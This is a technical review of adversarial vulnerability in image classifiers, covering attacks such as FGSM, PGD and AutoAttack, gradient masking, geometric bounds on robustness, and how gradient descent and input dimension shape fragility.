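# How training length and representation structure affect adversarial vulnerability in deep networks

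## Adversarial examples and how vulnerability is measured

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph into a label for what it shows. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network's answer changes although the correct answer does not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first found that hardly perceptible changes could make accurate image classifiers fail, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known example in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small to see.

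Random noise does far less damage than adversarial distortion. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced two small networks to 0% accuracy with an average adversarial distortion of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either network.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial vulnerability. Some attribute it to the inputs or the training data, and others to how tightly the network packs concepts into its internal activations or how long it was trained. Testing any of these explanations requires a reliable measure of vulnerability, which is surprisingly hard to get.

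### What happens inside a network

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The vector of activations a layer produces for an input is its representation of that input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved stroke in a digit, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Szegedy and colleagues gave early evidence for treating features as directions when they found that the images that most strongly activated a random direction in a layer shared visible traits, much as those that most strongly activated a single unit did.

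The last layer produces one score per possible answer, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The gradient of the loss measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Standard training does this on unaltered examples.

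An attacker uses the same gradient calculation as training, but holds the weights fixed and finds how the loss changes with each number in the input.

### Budgets, and how small changes add up

Every attack needs a limit, or the attacker could swap the image for another one. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attack may make, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, while the L2 norm limits the straight-line length of the whole change. Values of ε under the two norms are not directly comparable, because changing each of d pixels by ε gives an L2 length of ε√d. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a formal definition: for an image x that the network correctly classifies as c, an adversarial example is any valid image z within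 distance ε of x that the network does not classify as c. This definition does not check that c is still the correct label for z, so ε must be small enough to guarantee it.

Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each of d input numbers by a weight and adding up the products. Suppose every weight is either w or −w, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε (an L∞ budget). The attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Each change raises the score by εw, for a total of ε × d × w. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has d = 150,528. With w = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, each change contributes about 0.00004, and together they raise the score by 5.9. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions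 would cancel and the typical shift would be ε × √d × w, or about 0.015.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear account of adversarial examples on this sum. They argued that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and that near-linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. The linear account assumes that w stays steady as d grows, since weights that shrank in proportion to 1/d would cancel the effect.

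The account also gave them a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the loss as linear around the input and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds exactly the worst L∞ change. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM at ε = 0.25, a large perturbation that still leaves the digits readable to people. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM examples at the same ε. An attack this crude should fail against a strongly non-linear function, so Goodfellow and colleagues counted its success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

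Later measurements contradict the claim that networks are strictly linear between an image and its FGSM counterpart. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one, so strict linearity would place both points in the same region. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), they lie in different regions, and there is more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The network could still be approximately linear between the two points if its gradient changes at every boundary but keeps roughly the same direction. That would be enough for many small aligned changes to the input to add up to a large change in the output.

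### From one step to a standard test

If the slope changes along the way, an attacker does better to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. It usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the update

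x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ]

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness at that budget, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports typical figures for a small network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing. After standard training, the network correctly classified 91.6% of unaltered test images, but 0% under PGD at an L∞ budget of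 0.1.

Adversarial training narrows that gap. It generates adversarial examples afresh as the network learns and trains on those. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum over changes δ within the budget: loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label. The attack solves the inner problem, and gradient descent works on the outer one. Durgule's network took half its training loss from ordinary images and half from PGD examples at ε = 0.1. It reached 73.0% robust accuracy at that budget, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 86.0%. At ε = 0.2 its robust accuracy was only 8.4%, so a robustness figure means little without its budget. Random noise cannot replace the attack during training. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% with adversarial training, whereas training with random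 noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% to 90%.

PGD can miss adversarial examples, and Croce and Hein traced many of these failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. Square Attack uses no gradients and only queries the network with altered images. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%.

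### Gradient masking

Some of those inflated figures are due to gradient masking. Gradient attacks need a useful gradient, and a network without one can appear robust without being any harder to fool. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

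High confidence alone can cause masking through rounding. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is the correct logit minus the wrong one. A confident network has a large m, which makes e^−m tiny. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) showed that in the 32-bit numbers most networks use, adding e^−m to 1 gives exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6, so the loss becomes exactly 0. The part of the gradient that runs through the correct logit rounds to zero at the same point. The part that runs through the wrong logit lasts until m reaches about 88, beyond which e^−m is too small to store and the whole gradient is zero.

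PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient works as well as a large one if it is accurate. If the gradient is zero, however, the update leaves the image unchanged, and the evaluator counts the network as having withstood the attack. Rounding can also distort gradients before they vanish. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this distortion, which depends on the gap between the two largest logits. The paper's attack rescales the logits by that gap before computing the loss.

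Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the full effect in networks with no defence. They trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. When one of these, a ResNet-20 (a common design for image recognition), was trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubble images tested. They also worked through two similar-looking marks by hand. One gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and its gradient vanished. The other gave logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of 36.6, and its gradient did not vanish. The two margins fall on either side of the limit of 88 that Barron and colleagues later described.

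The cure was a different loss. Croce and Hein had proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which takes the gap between the correct logit and the best wrong one and divides it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Ballot bubbles have only two classes, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the divisor and attacked the plain difference. No exponential enters the calculation, and nothing rounds away. They then ran the self-adjusting version of PGD with each loss. For the ResNet-20, robust accuracy came out as follows:

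| Training images | Loss in the attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles and borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear bubbles and borderline marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

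At ε = 255/255 the attacker can replace every pixel, turning a blank bubble into a filled one, so no working classifier can withstand the attack. The 100% in the first row therefore cannot reflect real robustness. Athalye and colleagues list this result as a warning sign of masking. Another sign on their list is an attack that gains nothing from a larger budget, which appears in the third row. In the second row, the network trained only on clear bubbles still resisted the better attack at small budgets, so masking had exaggerated its robustness but did not account for all of it.

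Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to see this without a defence in place. The same effect had appeared years before in defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network in a way that inflates its logits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and that the gradients then rounded to zero in 32-bit numbers. Earlier attacks all failed on the distilled networks, though not all for this reason, while the paper's new attacks succeeded every time. Croce and Hein later took a published defence on which PGD was failing and divided the network's logits by a constant. PGD then began to work, even though the division changes none of the network's decisions.

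Long training can instead make the logits larger. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) kept training small networks after they classified every training example correctly. The updates then mostly scaled up the logits, which lowered the loss without changing the predictions, until rounding made the loss on many examples exactly zero. Most of these runs used no weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. On similar arithmetic tasks, using a loss that avoids this rounding error, Barron and colleagues found that margins leveled off near 18 with weight decay and kept growing without it. A margin of 18 is well below the 88 at which the gradient vanishes completely, so the risk of reaching that point depends on how a network is trained as well as for how long.

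Gradient masking makes a confident network late in training look more robust than it is. A report that robustness appears late in training therefore has to show that its attack does not depend on the scale of the logits, or include an attack that does not use gradients. Masking is less of a concern for a report that vulnerability grows with training, because it would have hidden the growth.

### Four explanations to test

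The first candidate explanation is input geometry, meaning properties of the input space and the data, such as dimension and the distance between classes, that don't depend on what the network represents. The linear sum above is its simplest form, though that sum also depends on the weights. If geometry is the main cause of vulnerability, then vulnerability should vary with input dimension and class spacing, and should barely move when an experimenter changes the network's internal layout but not the data.

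A second explanation, which Durgule credits to Ilyas and colleagues, is that attacks exploit non-robust features in the data. These are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. On this view, the network has learned real patterns in its training set, and an adversarial example causes an error by reversing them. Removing these patterns from the training images should then make a network more robust, even under standard training.

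The superposition explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to the network's representation. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Activating one feature therefore disturbs the readout of others, which is called interference. An attacker could add up many small disturbances inside the network, much as the sign attack adds up small changes to many pixels. If so, a network forced to pack more features into the same number of dimensions should become easier to attack when the inputs and task are held fixed.

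The last explanation is training length. It predicts that checkpoints from a single training run will differ in robust accuracy even after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off. It does not predict whether robust accuracy will rise or fall. In some experiments vulnerability grows, while in others robust accuracy rises late in training, which is called delayed robustness.

All four explanations can be partly true. The input dimension might limit how much damage small changes can do, while the data supply the fragile patterns, and the packing and the length of training determine how much a particular network depends on them. An experiment can tell the explanations apart only if it varies one of these factors and holds the others constant.

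## What has been proved about input dimension and gradient descent

Some proofs about adversarial examples hold for every possible classifier because they use only the geometry of the input space. Others show that gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the same data. A different training method might avoid a weakness that comes from gradient descent, but no training method can remove one that follows from the geometry.

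### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The network has to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a random point is on. The attack moves a point only along its own sphere, so the correct answer never changes.

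The squares of the n coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly every point on the sphere therefore lies very close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of quantities that depend on many independent coordinates to stay close to their typical value.

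Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere and its errors form a cap around the north pole. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the cap begins at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 away from an error, although two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. On a three-dimensional sphere, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it.

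Errors covering the same area in any other shape would be closer, on average, to the rest of the sphere than a cap is. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shapes grow least when they expand outwards. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues follows directly from it. If a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere is p, with p at least 0.5, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 0.99 into 2.33. Under this bound, doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 means cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that for normally distributed data, half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) take the place of caps.

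Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million weights, and measured them at several points during training. At each error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that geometry allows for all three designs. This is good evidence for the geometric explanation on this task, since such different designs should have differed more if their internal layout mattered much. Another network classified 20 million random points without a mistake, yet the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

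However, the theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes how to build a near-perfect robust classifier for these spheres from a modest amount of data. Gilmer and colleagues also obtained a perfect classifier by training a "quadratic network" on unlimited fresh data. This network squares its hidden activations, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients, and it makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. All 500 were in that range after training. When the network was trained on a million points instead, 325 coefficients were outside the range, even though the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

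They then started the quadratic network from a perfect setting and kept training. The average loss went down, but after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. Training can lower the average loss by raising confidence on most points while making a few rare points worse. Training therefore determines whether the network makes any errors on the spheres, and if it does, geometry determines how close they are.

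### Real images do not fill their space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument from spheres to the cube of all possible images, in which each of n pixel values lies between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class's images, where U = 1 means that they are spread evenly over the whole cube and a larger U means that they crowd together somewhere. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of an image that the classifier labels differently, with a probability of at least

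1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

This formula does not depend on the dimension n, while typical distances inside the cube grow with √n. With U = 2 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.9%. In a cube of 3,072 dimensions, the size of a 32×32-pixel colour image, two random points are about 23 apart, so a change of length 1 is small by comparison.

The theorem applies however the classifier was built or trained, but it assumes that the classifier labels every point in the cube, including meaningless static, and that U is not enormous. The second assumption is a serious problem for images. If each pixel in a class of 784-pixel images varied evenly and independently over half of its range, U would be 2⁷⁸⁴. The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 9.3, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by a third of the full scale. Neighbouring pixels in real images also tend to have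 similar values, which concentrates the images in an even smaller part of the cube.

The result is weaker still for the L∞ norm. The same formula holds, but the perturbation budgets of interest are far below 1. At ε = 16/255 the formula gives a negative number even when U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues give a sharper version for classes that occupy a very small part of the cube, but they also note that some regions expand almost as slowly as the formula allows, so no proof could improve the general L∞ bound by much. They conclude, partly from comparing digit images enlarged to several sizes, that vulnerability depends mainly on the data distribution and much less on dimension.

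Gilmer and colleagues tested how far from the images geometry allows errors to lie on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut the space along a direction in which digits vary a great deal, which gave them a region that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of the images had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. No actual classifier has its errors in the constructed region, but the region shows that a similar error rate is compatible with errors five times farther away. Something besides geometry must therefore have brought the network's errors so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise presents the sphere bound as a warning and expresses doubt that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

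### Why random noise misses what an attack finds

Geometry gives a much better account of why random noise does so little damage. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, considered a point at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. If someone picks a random change from a ball of radius δ around the point, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

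½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For an input with n = 3,072 dimensions, random noise up to ten times as long as the shortest attack has at most about a 1 in 10 million chance of crossing the decision boundary. This is because the noise is spread over thousands of directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary. The result assumes that the boundary is flat near the input, but assumes nothing about the data or training.

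The mathematicians, from King's College London, Leicester and Edinburgh, then added data to the model. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier divides the space with a plane halfway between them. The density of each class may be uneven, but only up to a constant factor. With evenly filled balls and ε = 0.05 in 10,000 dimensions, the centres are only 0.1 apart, yet the classifier errs on fewer than 2 points in a million. A change of length 0.1 can still flip all but about 2 in a million. Both results follow from concentration of measure, since nearly all of each ball lies close to the slice through its centre parallel to the plane, and therefore about 0.05 from the plane. The model assumes that the classes are this close together, so it cannot explain why trained networks put their boundaries so near to real images.

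Sutton and colleagues also tested networks on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A gradient attack flipped about 90% of the test images. They then added random noise to each of these vulnerable images 2,000 times. Noise up to five times as long as the attack flipped 2.6% of them, and noise up to ten times as long flipped 41%. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 attempts at ten times the distance should flip at most about 0.02%. The real boundaries may be curved, or the attack may have overstated the distance to them because it searched along a single direction. Overstating the distance by a little more than half would be enough to explain the difference. On ImageNet photographs, which have 49 times as many input values, noise ten times as long as the attack flipped 1.4% of the vulnerable images for one network and 2.5% for another. This fits the predicted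 effect of dimension, although the networks and tasks also differed.

### Fragility before training

A network can be vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations even before training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, with random weights like those used at the start of training. They proved that, for a fixed input whose values are no larger than 1, a single gradient step of bounded length reverses the sign of the output with a probability of at least 95%. An input of N numbers usually has a length of about √N, so the step is about 1/√N of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. No attack on such a network can succeed with a much smaller change to the input.

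The proof has three steps. First, the output of a random network is rarely larger than a constant a. Second, its gradient at the input is rarely smaller than a constant C. Third, the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so it stays at least 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to take it from a to below zero. The third step is the hardest to prove, and it depends on the input dimension being large.

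The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness assumption excludes the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers ReLU networks of any width, but its perturbation is longer and it gives no method for finding it. A related theorem connects the size of an untrained network's gradients to its input dimension.

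Random networks are fragile even though they have no training and no learned features to pack together, so fragility requires neither. But the labels a random network assigns are meaningless. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) object in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that trained networks are not random, so proofs about random networks cannot account for adversarial examples in networks that have learned a task.

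### Where gradient descent leads

A large network can usually fit its training examples in many ways, and gradient descent tends towards one kind of solution. This tendency is called implicit bias. Researchers studied it mainly to understand why trained networks do well on new data, but it also affects robustness.

Consider a network that produces a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other. Once every example is on the correct side, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights, as in the long runs of Prieto and colleagues. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, worked out which directions are possible. In the limit, the weights θ point towards a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

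minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ · score(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This is equivalent to finding the largest margin that weights of a fixed size can achieve, so researchers call it margin maximisation. A solution of the first-order conditions is not necessarily the best solution to the problem. The theorem also assumes that training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and has already classified every example correctly.

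Maximising the margin of a linear classifier makes it more robust, because it moves the boundary farther from the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that margin maximisation can reduce robustness in a two-layer ReLU network. Their inputs are d-dimensional vectors of length √d that are nearly orthogonal to one another. Some network can classify such data robustly against any perturbation up to a constant fraction of √d. But if each class has a fixed share of the m training examples, every network that gradient flow can reach in the limit is vulnerable to a perturbation of order √(d/m).

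### A worked example with 100 clusters

In a simple example, 100 cluster centres in 10,000 dimensions each have length 100 and are all at right angles to one another. Fifty are in the positive class and fifty in the negative. A single neuron can separate the classes if its weight vector w is the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. At any positive centre, the neuron's score is 100² = 10,000, because the other 99 centres contribute nothing. By Pythagoras, w has length √100 × 100 = 1,000. The centre's distance to the boundary is the score divided by that length, or 10.

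The attack moves the input one unit along each cluster centre's direction, away from positive centres and towards negative ones. Each of the 100 moves lowers the score by 100, and together they bring it to zero. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the total change has a length of only √100 = 10. The moves add up as they do in the sign attack on a linear classifier, with cluster directions in place of pixels.

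Now suppose a classifier keeps the clusters separate by assigning each input to its nearest centre and then looking up that centre's class. Two centres are 100√2, or about 141, apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them, so this classifier tolerates a change of about 70, seven times as much as the single neuron. Both classify every centre correctly, so ordinary test accuracy would not distinguish them. Random noise would not distinguish them either, because noise with a typical length of 100 moves an input by only about 1 along w, far short of the 10 needed to change the single neuron's classification.

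Margin maximisation helps explain why training would produce the fragile solution. Vardi and colleagues compared two hand-built networks, and their comparison also applies to the 100 clusters. Both networks give each centre its own neuron. In the robust network, each neuron has a negative bias (a constant added to its sum) that keeps its output at zero at every centre but its own. The fragile network has no biases, and its weights are half as long. Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 at every centre, so margin maximisation favours the fragile network for its smaller weights. But at each centre, all the fragile network's other neurons are on the verge of activating. A small push towards the 50 opposing centres activates 50 neurons at once, and a change of about 14 flips the classification. Giving each cluster its own neuron is therefore not enough for robustness, because the network also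 has to suppress weak activations.

None of this requires superposition, since there are far fewer clusters than dimensions and their directions are at right angles. The fragile classifier is vulnerable because many small changes add up in its final score. The ratio between the two classifiers' tolerances grows with the square root of the number of clusters, so the effect is weak when there are few clusters. With 10 clusters, the fragile classifier would tolerate a change of about 32, and the robust one would still tolerate about 70.

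### From training points to new data

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers only the training examples, which must be fewer than the dimensions. Frei and colleagues removed both limits. Their training set can be much larger than the dimension d. The data come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, and each class contains a fixed share of the clusters. Under these conditions, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new examples accurately but is vulnerable to a perturbation of order √(d/k), although there is a network that withstands a perturbation of order √d. For tight clusters, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust.

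In both papers, the same perturbation, up to its sign, works on every input the result covers. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it also works on every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach, however wide the network is. This matches Szegedy and colleagues' observation that an image altered to fool one network often fools others.

Vardi and colleagues tested their result with up to d^1.5 training examples, far more than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples ended up at or near the minimum margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's predictions on all of these. The results were almost the same for networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons. But to get close to the limit, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, raising the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps. Ordinary training stops long before that, and neither theorem covers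 a network that is still far from the limit.

### A result for limited training time

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent step by step instead of studying only its limit. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two classes made up of k orthogonal clusters. They proved that every neuron on the positive side learns nearly the same average of the positive cluster centres, and every neuron on the negative side learns an average of the negative ones, which they call feature averaging. In the example above with 100 clusters, the attack of length 10 halves the signal on the positive side and raises the signal on the negative side from zero to the same level. The trained network therefore fails at the same distance as the single neuron.

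The theorem covers training from a number of steps of order 1/η, where η is the learning rate, to a number that grows roughly exponentially in √k. Throughout that period, accuracy on unaltered inputs is nearly perfect and robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is nearly zero. The theorem therefore rules out delayed robustness at that radius during that period, but it does not imply that vulnerability will grow.

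The theorem needs strong assumptions. The input dimension must be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For 100 clusters that is 10²⁰, so the worked example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The starting weights and the learning rate must also be very small, and only the first layer learns. Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in an experiment with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, which is also well outside the range of the proof. This suggests that the dimension requirement comes more from the method of proof than from the effect.

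### Changing the labels or the activation function

More detailed labels can prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues proved that if a network is trained to predict the cluster instead of just the class, each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier then withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant. The paper also describes a network that fits the detailed labels perfectly and is still fragile, so the robustness depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent as well as on the labels.

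To test this on images, they trained deep networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, either with all ten labels or with the ten classes merged into two. They converted the ten-label networks' outputs into two-class answers and attacked both kinds of network on the two-class task. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust on both datasets. This supports the theory well beyond two-layer networks, although the attack was ordinary PGD, which gradient masking can defeat.

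The activation function also matters. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) keeps the clustered data and two-class labels but replaces the ReLU with a version that raises each activation to a power p and corrects for the length of the neuron's weights. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. In the worked example, the attack of length 10 activates each opposing neuron at 1% of full strength. Cubing reduces this to one millionth, so 50 such neurons contribute almost nothing. The network now tolerates a change of about 70, the same as the nearest-centre classifier.

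Min and Vidal proved these tolerances for idealised networks, but it is partly a conjecture that training reaches such networks. They proved that, early in training on a simplified dataset, neurons near the average of their class's centres stay there when p = 1 but are not drawn to it when p is 3 or more. Experiments with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions supported the unproved part. The ordinary network learned the two class averages, while the network with p = 3 learned every centre and was much more robust.

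The new activation also helped on real data. When Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell odd digits from even ones, robust accuracy under the self-adjusting version of PGD rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered digits rose slightly. A high power can make gradients very small, so masking is possible, but the advantage also held under several types of attack when the networks classified individual digits. The hidden activations spread over more directions than in the ordinary network, and Min and Vidal suspect that this made the networks more robust. The neurons did not learn one digit each, although the theory for ideal clusters would suggest that they do.

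## Experiments that change the inputs or the training data

The sphere and cube theorems assume data that spread out over many dimensions, but photographs fill a smaller part of the input space as their resolution rises, and the extra detail should make them easier to classify. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) therefore looks for the effect of dimension in the classifier instead of the data. It proves that an untrained network is more vulnerable when it has more inputs, then tests whether this remains true after training by enlarging a set of images.

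### Why more inputs mean larger gradients

For a small L∞ budget ε, the sign attack raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of its components' absolute values). Vulnerability to small attacks therefore depends on how this norm grows with the number of inputs, d.

For a single neuron connected to all d inputs, designers usually draw the starting weights at random with a variance of 1/d, which keeps the neuron's output about the same size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then about 1/√d. The gradient with respect to each input is the weight on that input, so the gradient's L1 norm is about d × 1/√d = √d. The norm therefore grows more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues predicted, because they assumed weights of a fixed size, which makes it grow in proportion to d. Starting weights small enough to stop the growth would make the signal in a deep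 network fade out before it reached the last layer.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the argument to deep ReLU networks. The gradient of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it outputs zero. Because the weights are random with mean zero, the cross terms average out, and the expected square of the gradient is the sum of the expected squares for the individual paths. A neuron with n inputs starts with weights of variance 2/n, and its ReLU is active about half the time, so each step along a path contributes a factor of 1/n. Widening a hidden layer adds paths but shrinks these factors in proportion, so the effects cancel and leave only a factor of 1/d from the input layer, where d is the number of input pixels. Each component of the gradient is therefore about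 1/√d in size, and the L1 norm grows as √d, whatever the network's depth or width.

The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. It also assumes that the weights are independent of one another, which is no longer true after training. The network's design also has some effect, because layers that average neighbouring activations have smaller weights than the theorem assumes. In a test with 20 trained networks of each design, networks with averaging layers were more robust than those that shrank the image in other ways, but less robust than the theory predicted.

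### Enlarging images without adding information

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels square to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block. The largest versions have 196,608 inputs, 64 times as many as the originals, but contain no additional information. The researchers trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size and attacked them using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range.

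After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. On the training images the gradients shrank until they no longer depended on size at all, so the theorem's prediction held only for images the network had not seen. (Networks stopped early were less vulnerable than fully trained ones.)

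Copying pixels leaves the spacing of the classes unchanged relative to the attack. At the largest size, the L2 distance between any two images and the L2 length of an attack that changes every pixel by ε are both eight times what they were. A network could still average each block back into one pixel and then apply the small-image classifier. No L∞ attack of size ε can move a block's average by more than ε, so this network would be as robust on the large images as on the small ones. The extra vulnerability therefore comes from what standard training does with the extra inputs, since the geometry does not require it. Adversarial training weakened and eventually removed the dependence of vulnerability on image size. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then the same at all four sizes, as if the networks had learned to shrink the images first.

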